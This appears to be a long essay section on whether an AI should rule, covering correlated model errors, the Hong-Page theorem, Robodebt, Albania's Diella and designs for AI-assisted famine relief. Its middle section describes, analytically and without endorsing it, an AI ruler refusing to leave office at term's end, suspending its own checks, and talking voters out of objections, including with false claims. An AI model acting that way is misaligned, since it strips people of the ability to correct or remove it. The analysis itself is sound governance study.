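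Subjects' silence can also affect the AI's later versions. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) concluded from six studies that government control of the media already affects what language models write, by shaping the text developers train them on. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board found models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech as governments of freer countries. The board's result alone does not identify the cause. But if an AI ruler's subjects stopped criticising it, its next version would have less criticism to learn from and could mistake their silence for approval, even if nobody meant to deceive it.

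### Why many copies are not many opinions

Defenders of AI rule might reply that the ruler could run a million copies of itself and have them examine every decision and vote on it. The value of the vote depends on how often the copies make the same mistakes.

If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), *N* judges are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

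independent ones. As *N* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.9, a million copies are worth about 1.1 independent judges.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. In one test, the copies roughly estimated unknown quantities, a kind of task on which human crowds sometimes do well. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the average of 30 copies. About 87% of the squared error was shared by the copies, so averaging could not remove it. On mathematics questions, copies did much better when they could revise their answers after seeing other copies' work, but seeing the work of one other copy helped as much as seeing the work of 29.

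These models were small, and most had to answer before explaining their reasoning, so a powerful AI that thinks for longer might benefit more. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it unless they get outside feedback.

Using different models to check an AI ruler would help less than one might hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. If that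 trend continues, the models best able to check an AI ruler will also be the most likely to share its errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so models with the right answer were sometimes outvoted.

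Some mixtures of models are less prone to shared mistakes than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how much smaller their texts became when compressed together, since texts with shared patterns compress further. The least similar pairs showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, but they still failed together more often than chance would predict.

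Voters share errors too, because they read the same newspapers and live through the same recessions. If the correlation between their errors were 0.1, an electorate of fifty million would be equivalent to only ten independent judges. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) mentions research suggesting that a crowd's advantage over one randomly chosen member is often modest.

Elections therefore correct mistakes less well than a simple theory of wise crowds implies. A free press and independent courts do not average opinions. One doctor who notices an unusual illness can publish her evidence, and one family can sue. In the legal test, someone in the group nearly always had the right answer, but the group had no way to recognise it. Institutions that let a single dissenter demand a hearing at least give the evidence a chance to affect the decision.

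### What Hong and Page proved about diversity

Hong and Page's theorem, which epistemic democrats cite in favour of diverse groups, proves less than they often suggest.

The theorem concerns problem-solvers who improve a proposed solution until they get stuck. It assumes that each sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution, that whenever one is stuck there another can make progress, and that one solver is better on average than the others. For example, suppose there are four plans for sharing out grain, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and two planners who try to improve whatever plan they receive.

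| Starting plan | Better planner alone | Weaker planner alone | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |

Ten copies of the better planner would still average 3.5, because they all get stuck in the same places. According to the theorem, a large enough team drawn at random from a much larger pool will beat a team of the same size made up of the pool's best individuals. The pool contains so many copies of the best problem-solver that the second team is made up entirely of those copies.

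Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) presents its result as relevant to choosing teams. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson replies that the result does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that the whole group always finds the best answer and that no individual always does, so the group will obviously beat copies of one individual. She also points out that an employer can't hire fifty copies of the same applicant.

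Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten random problem-solvers beat the ten best. When Thompson repeated it with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, these groups did worse than the median random group. In her view, the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

Other scholars disagree about how damaging this is. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, but finds her point about randomness valuable. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) goes further than she does and constructs a theorem of the same style in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but concludes that Hong and Page's models give no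 reliable evidence of when.

Thompson criticizes the theorem for relying on copies, noting that algorithms can duplicate one another exactly, unlike people. This assumption makes the theorem a poor guide to hiring, but it is fairly realistic for a government made up of copies of one AI. If that AI gets stuck on a problem, more copies of it will not help, but a different mind might.

The theorem doesn't establish how often the AI would get stuck, or whether the people it ruled could do better when it did. If the AI always found the best solution, the theorem's first assumption would not hold, and nobody could improve on its decisions.

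### Checks that the ruler can remove

An AI ruler could try to make its mistakes more likely to be corrected by appointing critics to look for flaws in its plans, promising to step down after a fixed term, or governing under a constitution. Under the invented figures given at the start, it would be safer than the elected government if these measures caught more than half of its mistakes.

The chance that internal critics get a mistake corrected is the chance that they spot it times the chance that the ruler accepts their objection. Critics similar to the ruler might spot only 40% of its mistakes, so it would correct fewer than half even if it accepted every valid objection. Critics built very differently might spot 80%, and the ruler would then have to accept at least 62.5% of their valid objections to correct half of its mistakes. That rate is hard to reach because a capable ruler will already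 have fixed the mistakes it could easily see, so the remaining objections are mostly ones it has considered and rejected.

A fixed term is a stronger promise. Dictators in the Roman Republic took emergency powers for at most six months, and for a long time nearly all of them gave those powers up. Then Julius Caesar, who had an army loyal to him, became dictator for life. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's government make laws without it for four years. By 1937 its only members were Nazis and their guests, and it renewed the law that year and in 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943. The time limit stayed in the law, but nobody who opposed Hitler had the power to enforce it.

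Caesar and Hitler were not benevolent, but a benevolent ruler can also have reason to break such a promise. Suppose an AI ruler reaches the end of its term and expects its elected successors to make five times as many grave mistakes as it would. If it cares more about its subjects than about its promises, it will want to stay. People would have appointed it because they believed it judged better than any elected government, and the same belief would justify its refusing to leave. An AI that valued keeping its word above all else might leave, but its subjects would be relying on it to have that value.

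A check that the ruler can revoke can still prevent some mistakes. For example, an AI ruler might adopt a rule that it must publish its reasoning and wait 30 days before any order likely to cause more than 1,000 deaths. This would catch mistakes that new evidence exposes within the month. But the AI would suspend the rule whenever it was sure that waiting would cause deaths. The rule would therefore protect people from its hasty decisions but not from its confident mistakes, which would be most of the mistakes made by a ruler that rarely acts in haste.

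Engineers could try to make a limit on the AI, such as a ban on closing newspapers, impossible to revoke. If people enforced it with a key that could block the AI's orders, the AI would no longer be the ruler. It would still rule, within limits, if the ban were built into it and nobody held a key. A built-in ban could be a real safeguard, but it would cover only the dangers its designers had foreseen, and the AI would decide what counted as a newspaper.

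Representative systems can also lose their checks. The German parliament voted away its own powers in 1933, after the police had arrested many of the members who would have voted against doing so. Every constitution depends on people to enforce it. A president who ignores an election result still needs the help of people who can refuse to cooperate, but an AI ruler served by copies of itself could cancel a promise without anyone else's help.

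### Whether voters could judge an AI that argues better than they do

To correct a government's mistakes, voters must also judge for themselves how well it is doing. An AI that could talk them out of their objections would make correction less likely without breaking any rule.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI's ability to persuade in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In three of them, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved listeners 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the AI did not close the gap. Among listeners who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those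 who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

The AI seems to have outperformed the coached debaters by making more factual claims. It made about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Whether listeners thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

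If an electorate began 60% against a policy and responded as these listeners did, opposition would fall to about 31%. But the listeners were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and many voters would not talk for that long. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. Persuasion would therefore matter most just before a vote, or if people talked to the AI every week.

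Voters who suffer a policy's effects have evidence that does not depend on anyone's rhetoric. If a policy caused a famine in the north of a country, an AI ruler would find it difficult to persuade northerners that there was no famine. It could more easily persuade southerners, whose shops were full, that reports from the north were exaggerated. It might also persuade northerners that the alternative, closing the ports, would have been worse, and they would have no way to check.

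Persuasive AI threatens representative systems as much as AI rule, since an elected government could use it to defend its mistakes. The government's opponents could use AI too, if they had access to equally persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that equal access might only shift power to the companies that build the models, because those companies can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

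The effect on an AI ruler is less obvious, because its subjects cannot remove it whatever they believe. But a sincere AI that was wrong might still convince its critics, since it would explain its decision as fluently as one that was right. It would then lose the objections that might have revealed its mistake.

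## Designing AI-assisted government

A country can use AI in government without making it the ruler. It could let an AI send flood warnings on its own authority, have it draft a budget for ministers to amend, and keep it away from the army. For each kind of decision, the country can ask how much it would gain from the AI's judgement and what people could still do if the AI were wrong.

### Five levels of authority

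An AI can advise, draft, decide within limits, veto or rule. In the grain case, the five levels would work like this.

| Level | What the AI does | What its better judgement gains | How people can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Forecasts hunger with the ports open and closed | Better information, if ministers use it | Every means they have now |
| Drafting | Writes the export order for a minister to sign | Better orders, sooner | Every means they have now, if somebody checks the draft |
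| Deciding within limits | Sets each port's weekly export quota under a law | Fast and consistent decisions | Appeal against a quota, or change the law |
| Vetoing | Can block an order to export grain | Fewer harmful orders | Every means they have now against an order, few against a veto |
| Ruling | Opens and closes the ports | Everything the AI can offer | Petition the AI |

An adviser's judgement helps only if somebody acts on it. A cabinet under pressure from exporters can read an excellent forecast of famine and still allow food to leave the country. The advice can also be worse than it looks. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, if they were warned about its limits. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that the developer kept the program's workings secret,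 and that later research found the program no more accurate than untrained volunteers who knew very little about each case. But the court did not allow the score to determine the sentence, so a defendant could still ask the judge to disregard it.

Letting an AI draft policy gives it more influence, because a busy minister tends to change only what looks wrong. South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 because it cited sources that did not exist. According to iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, the responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, said his office had examined the substance closely but had not checked the bibliography. The mistake did little damage because the policy was only a draft and outsiders could read it. Outsiders could not have checked a secret military plan in the same way.

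Central banks are a precedent for letting an AI make decisions within limits. Elected politicians set the bank's mandate and choose its leaders, and the bank sets interest rates without asking them. Rost notes that this works because legislators have their own economists and can tell whether inflation is on target.

Australian departments officially stop short of this level. The industry department says it makes no AI decisions that affect people without human oversight, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. The tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, whose summaries an AI writes, describes a planned trial in which AI would read the documents in a claim and trained officials would decide it. But a department can easily remove safeguards that it wrote itself. The same source lists commitments that Veterans' Affairs dropped in February 2026,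 including one that staff would check all the information produced by a tool called CLIKChat.

An AI veto is useful against disasters that someone has to order. An AI that could block a nuclear launch would add a second judgement where one person now decides alone, although it might also block a justified order. A veto is much less useful against neglect, because it cannot make a cabinet send food. It could cause a famine if the AI wrongly blocked the relief budget. A legislature that can override the veto with a two-thirds vote loses some time but keeps its authority. If nobody can override it, the AI effectively rules over everything the veto covers.

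### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that did not use AI, shows what can go wrong when a machine decides within limits and appeals are weak. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used a computer program to find people who had supposedly been overpaid. Payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the program often took their annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26, and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

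Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. She received A$550 a fortnight while unemployed. Under a simplified rule, that payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The program would assume that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would entitle her to only

550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100.

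It would therefore claim back A$450 for each of 13 fortnights. She would receive a bill for A$5,850 although she owed nothing.

The department left recipients to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. If they could not, the department could deduct the money from their payments or tax refunds.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised officials that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal ministers considered in early 2015 did not mention the problem. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher body and produced a public ruling. The department cancelled or recalculated those debts and kept sending the same kind of bill to other people.

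The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid service. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averages alone. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that, which it agreed to refund, along with A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It had heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued the men for debts.

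Robodebt was far smaller than a famine, but it tests both arguments. A competent AI would not have confused a yearly average with a fortnightly income. The lawyers did not confuse them either, so a lack of intelligence in the government does not explain why the scheme began or lasted. The government expected large savings, and the 433,000 people it billed had little influence. They were equivalent to less than 3% of Australia's voters, and the governing coalition won two elections while the scheme was running.

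Appeals also failed because they corrected individual debts but left the rule in place, a problem that matters for any automated system. If 1% of the 433,000 people had appealed and all had won, nearly 429,000 would still have owed the money. A better design would automatically suspend a rule once a tribunal had rejected it in, say, five separate cases, and apply the tribunal's decision to everyone affected.

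It took more than three years, but one woman's court case ended the scheme because the government accepted that it had to obey the law. An AI ruler's subjects would have no court that could end such a scheme.

### What Albania's AI minister and the UAE's AI adviser have done

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister and promised that it would award all public contracts without corruption. Diella had helped people use a government website. The opposition called the appointment "ridiculous" and "unconstitutional", according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, which also notes that Diella was never going to handle procurement alone.

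A year later, it was still unclear what Diella did in public tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) cites an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network. The head of the procurement agency told the investigation that the project was still in development and that officials had barely finished writing its technical specifications. Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own, and no named person is legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court to decide who should be responsible.

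Prosecutors accuse managers at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group. AKSHI's director was under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for corruption. Still, the case shows that a machine with no personal interests cannot guarantee honest contracts, because people with such interests choose its data, write its instructions and can replace it.

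By mid-November 2026, Diella had presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama used the presentation to announce a second system, Gjoni, that would work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand. According to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. Diella was supposed to make decisions, but it is known to have done little beyond presenting and assisting.

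The manual checks Rama has promised would be better than a closed system. But a bidder who finds an error also needs someone independent who can cancel the contract.

The United Arab Emirates, a less democratic country, appointed an AI to a more modest role. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. It would analyse decisions as ministers discussed them and give technical advice. Two months earlier, the government had announced plans to use AI to draft and review laws, and it expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

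That figure was a forecast, and there is little public evidence of what the adviser has changed. The Cabinet meets in private, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the adviser influenced or whether ministers have ever followed its advice against their own judgement. Nobody elects the country's rulers, and half the members of its national council are appointed. Good advice could make such a government more competent, but it would not give residents any more power to object.

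### Tools that help people deliberate

AI could also help citizens take part in government. The best-known experiments used the Habermas Machine, which Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them and chose those likely to win broad support. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

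The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a fairly small advantage, and groups tended to agree more after the process than before it. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to resemble the British population. However, the system did not check facts. If four members of a group wrongly believed that nobody in the north was hungry, it could help them write a fair and popular statement based on that mistake.

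In later trials, researchers have tried to represent disagreement instead of seeking one statement for everyone. For Generative Social Choice, Sara Fish and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write a short list of statements that would represent a whole population. Any large enough group with a shared view should find at least one statement it supports. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs about 20 members to be sure of one. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

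Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that such results would hold in real politics. The participants were in an experiment, mostly considering questions with low stakes for them, so they had good reason to be open-minded. A statement may also win support because it is too vague to reveal what people disagree about. People who lose a vote can see how it was counted, but nobody can fully inspect or reproduce how a language model turns many opinions into one.

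Lazar and Manuali's criticism of AI summaries matters more for preventing disasters. Language models summarise common points well but often miss rare, important ones. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a grain policy and six report that children in their villages no longer eat every day. A summary of the 20 most common themes might leave out those reports. Human officials also miss things, but Lazar and Manuali argue that different officials tend to make different mistakes, while one model can repeat the same mistake in every consultation.

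Other researchers have trained models to stand in for individual voters. One project used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict people's political preferences, so that models could later take part in decisions for them, which busy voters might welcome. Lazar and Manuali object that such a model treats a person's views as fixed, when voters often change their minds by arguing with people who disagree. For example, a voter whose model supported open ports might feel differently a few months later, after talking to a cousin who is going hungry.

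The political economist Andy Hall is more hopeful about AI delegates, but his own experiments illustrate the difficulties. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he reports that after long stretches of tedious work, AI agents expressed different political attitudes. He also found that slightly rewording a shareholder proposal could easily reverse an AI's advice on how to vote. When he asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from fewer than 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing of substance.

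Even a perfect tool of this kind would mainly help the government learn what people want. That could lead the government to exclude fewer people's interests, but people would still lack power unless the government had to answer their objections or they could vote it out.

### Who counts as a member of society

A tool that adds up people's values also needs a list of the people to include. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that whoever draws up this list can bias the result without changing anybody's mind. He distinguishes three choices that every such system depends on: who has standing (whose values count), how to measure those values, and how to combine them.

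In a hypothetical port town of 100 people, 55 want to stop grain exports and 45 want to continue them. Fifteen of the 55 are seasonal workers. If the AI's designers count only permanent residents, the count is 40 against exports and 45 in favour, so exports continue. The AI could measure everyone's views accurately, add them up correctly and still give the exporters the result they wanted.

Baum warns that if an AI follows the combined values of everyone alive, a faction could change those values by killing the people who disagree with it. The AI would then find general support for the faction's views. He notes that past genocides have already had this effect, since Indigenous peoples' values would count for far less today than if so many had not died.

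Designers cannot settle who belongs to society by asking society, because they would first have to decide whom to ask. Some changes to who is included, such as giving women the vote, are improvements, so Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard for telling good changes from bad ones. This weakens a common defence of AI rule, that a benevolent AI would simply carry out what humanity wants, because someone has to decide what "humanity" includes before the AI can work out what humanity wants.

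Adding members can distort the total as much as removing them. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib warn that if each AI had a vote, anyone could win an election by paying for enough copies that shared their views. In the port town, a merchant who created 20 loyal AI voters would turn a 55–45 defeat into a 65–55 victory. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely serve a particular person and capping the combined vote share of all other AIs. They leave the best rule open, partly because nobody knows whether AIs have welfare that should count.

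Democracies have the same weakness, as voter suppression and rigged electoral districts show. But an electoral roll is public, and people who are missing from it can complain or sue. A government that used AI to aggregate opinions could offer the same safeguards by fixing in law whose opinions count, publishing the criteria and letting excluded people appeal to a court.

### Three proposals for keeping people in charge

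Hall, Lazar and Manuali, and Goldstein and Salib all want people to keep final authority, but they disagree about how directly an AI should be involved in political decisions.

Hall's "political superintelligence" is a set of tools for citizens and officials, and he divides the work into three layers. In the first, AI would give voters and governments better information. In the second, it would act as each citizen's delegate, for example by following council meetings, claiming benefits and suggesting how to vote. The third consists of rules to stop AI companies from controlling the other two. These tools would help people who lack the time to watch their government, and they might have helped people who received false debts under Robodebt to gather evidence and appeal.

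Hall sees the third layer as the hardest. A company that owns a citizen's delegate could change its behaviour at any time, including when the citizen wants to complain about that company. Company "constitutions" do not solve this, because the company writes, interprets and enforces them. He proposes outside review, in which each company would agree to let reviewers halt its work on the condition that its competitors accept the same terms.

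Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions. They argue that people with opposing interests need a procedure that is simple, secure and open to challenge, such as a majority vote with protection for basic rights. They still see uses for AI in public debate, such as moderating online discussion, translating information and explaining government services to people who struggle with official language.

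This rule would protect people's ability to object, but it could give up too much of what AI does well. Forecasting next month's hunger differs from judging whose interests should win. If officials could not use a language model's forecasts when deciding on relief, some people might die to preserve a procedure that the forecasts did not threaten. The case for the rule is much stronger when an AI's output settles a conflict of values, such as whether to protect northerners' lives or fund clinics.

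Goldstein and Salib would let a superintelligent AI recommend policies and defend them in public debate, but give it no special power to carry them out. Part of their argument is that even ignorant voters can remove a government when things go badly. This helps more in slow disasters than in fast ones.

Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic than Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that a state living on AI profits would ignore its citizens, as some oil states do. They reply that oil states own their source of income, whereas citizens could own the AI businesses that a future state would tax. These owners could refuse to pay taxes or could stop production, and politicians would still need a majority of votes. This reply is reasonable if ownership is widespread and elections still decide who governs. It is much less reassuring if the government owns one dominant AI that also runs the police,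 and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that politics could work very differently in such a world.

Their way of comparing systems also provides an argument against proposals to seize power for a good cause. They imagine well-meaning people who end democracy in the hope of creating a society with half the best possible value. If the plan has a 20% chance of working and is worth nothing when it fails, its expected value is only 10% of the best possible. A democracy that reliably achieves 45% is far better. The numbers are invented, but the comparison applies equally to an AI ruler whose benevolence nobody can confirm.

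### A test for AI authority within limits

Rost asks whether a superintelligent AI could hold a small, defined part of public authority. He imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution and assumes that it at least tries to do its job. A constitution limits it to a task such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. People can suspend or dissolve its role, and they must regularly vote to renew it. The AI would therefore make decisions within set limits, rather than rule.

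He applies a test with six parts and treats each as necessary.

| Part of the test | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can somebody demand answers and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
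| Non-domination | Can people effectively challenge its power? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it take only decisions that lower levels of government cannot handle? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government continue if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

The most useful finding for avoiding catastrophes is that several of these protections depend on the same human ability. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee or face new leadership. Rost argues that people who cannot follow a superintelligent AI's reasoning may also be unable to question it, judge its record or recognise when to challenge it. If so, several checks that normally fail at different times would fail together.

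The limits on the AI's task might also weaken without anyone breaking the law. Legislators who saw the AI do well at one job could vote to give it another. In a crisis, they could let it go beyond its mandate and approve this afterwards. The AI could also argue that solving a problem in its own field required control over a neighbouring field. Each step might look sensible, but after enough of them people would depend on an AI they had never decided to put in charge.

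The European Union shows how weak a formal limit can be. If enough national parliaments object that a proposed law belongs at national level, the European Commission has to review it but does not have to withdraw it. Twelve parliaments used this procedure in 2012 against a proposal about the right to strike. The Commission did not accept their objections, but withdrew the proposal because, it said, governments did not support it.

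Critics could say that a superintelligent AI was bound to fail the test, because its standards come from theories about governments that people can understand. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results, so the test does distinguish between cases. This shows that the test has some use, but an AI defined as beyond human understanding could hardly pass the part about legitimacy. The test is also stricter than the standards people apply to central banks or courts, because it treats every part as necessary.

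If the AI failed on legitimacy or non-domination, that would not by itself show that it would cause more famines. The framework's parts on accountability, corrigibility and resilience bear more directly on that question, but two of them depend on technical progress that may not come. The framework has one author, who runs an organisation that studies this kind of AI governance. He considers only a single AI and accepts that several AIs checking one another might do better on some parts, though they could also share errors.

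### Famine relief with an AI and a human veto

For the failed northern harvest, for example, a workable design would give the AI different levels of authority over different parts of the response.

Before any drought, the legislature would pass a law setting the budget for relief, who was entitled to it and what conditions would trigger it. The AI would forecast food shortages in each district every week. If the forecast shortage passed a fixed level, the AI could release cash and stored grain for 30 days without waiting for a minister. This would have helped in Bengal in 1943, where the government had famine codes but never officially declared a famine. Officials would test the forecasts by visiting randomly chosen villages, because the AI's own data sources might contain the same errors as its forecasts.

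Cash would often work better than food parcels where shops still had food, but the government would have to send food where there was nothing to buy. Goldstein and Salib argue more generally that people reveal information through what they buy, including things they could not easily explain to a planner. If families spent the cash on fuel instead of grain, the AI would learn something that its model of the harvest had missed.

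The AI would draft an order to close the ports, but the cabinet would decide whether to issue it, because the choice between northerners' safety and income for clinics depends on values. The AI would publish its forecast for each option, its main reasons and the assumptions that would change its advice. Ministers could reject the draft, but they would have to publish their reasons too, so that newspapers and voters could compare them with what happened.

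Anyone left out of the relief could appeal to a local panel authorized to send two weeks' food immediately. The panel would include people from the affected area and would not need the AI's approval. An AI could sort the appeals, but officials would read every appeal that reported a death and a random sample of the rest, since automatic summaries tend to miss rare warnings. If panels in several districts upheld appeals against the same rule, the government would have to suspend that rule everywhere, a mechanism Robodebt lacked.

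A court could suspend an unlawful order, and the legislature could reverse any part of the plan by a simple majority. The AI's power to release food would end after the season unless the legislature renewed it, which would make it harder for an emergency power to become permanent.

These safeguards cost time. Suppose each day without relief costs 50 lives, and officials need two days to review the whole plan. A seriously flawed plan would kill 10,000 people, and the review would catch half of such plans. If *p* is the chance of a serious flaw, the review saves more lives than it costs only if

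*p* × 0.5 × 10,000 > 2 × 50,

which means that *p* must be above 2%. If the AI made such mistakes in only 1% of its plans, reviewing everything first would cost 100 lives to save 50. Releasing food immediately and reviewing only the port order changes this. If each day's delay in closing the ports cost 5 lives, a two-day review would cost 10. If the port order were the part that could cause the 10,000 deaths, reviewing it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious flaw was above 0.2%.

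Hall makes a similar point about AI in government generally, warning that requiring a person to approve every decision would lose most of the benefit of speed. He would save human approval for the decisions where it matters most.

Appeals also use up food. Suppose 400 villages need help for 12 weeks and the AI finds 380 of them. Of the 20 it misses, 18 appeal, and so do 200 villages that could manage without help. Sending two weeks' food to all 218 would use about 10% more food than the original plan, and most of the extra would go to villages that did not need it. That is probably worthwhile to reach 18 starving villages, but less clearly so if the government's stores are nearly empty. The panels would then have to inspect villages before sending food, and some people would wait longer.

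Decisions could also be worse. Exporters might persuade the cabinet to reject a good plan, and a panel might favour its members' own villages. Publishing the AI's reasons could help merchants predict when the ports would close and ship grain out before then. The government could delay publishing the exact price levels for a week, but journalists would then have less time to find a mistake while it could still be corrected. A benevolent AI ruler would avoid most of these problems whenever its own plan was right.

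People can also lose the ability to take over from the AI. If officials always followed it, eventually few of them would know how to assess a harvest or organise a convoy, and the legislature's power to switch it off would be of little use. The government could have one district run its relief without the AI each year, with emergency supplies nearby. Relief there would probably be slower and less accurate, but the country would still have people who could run it when the AI failed.
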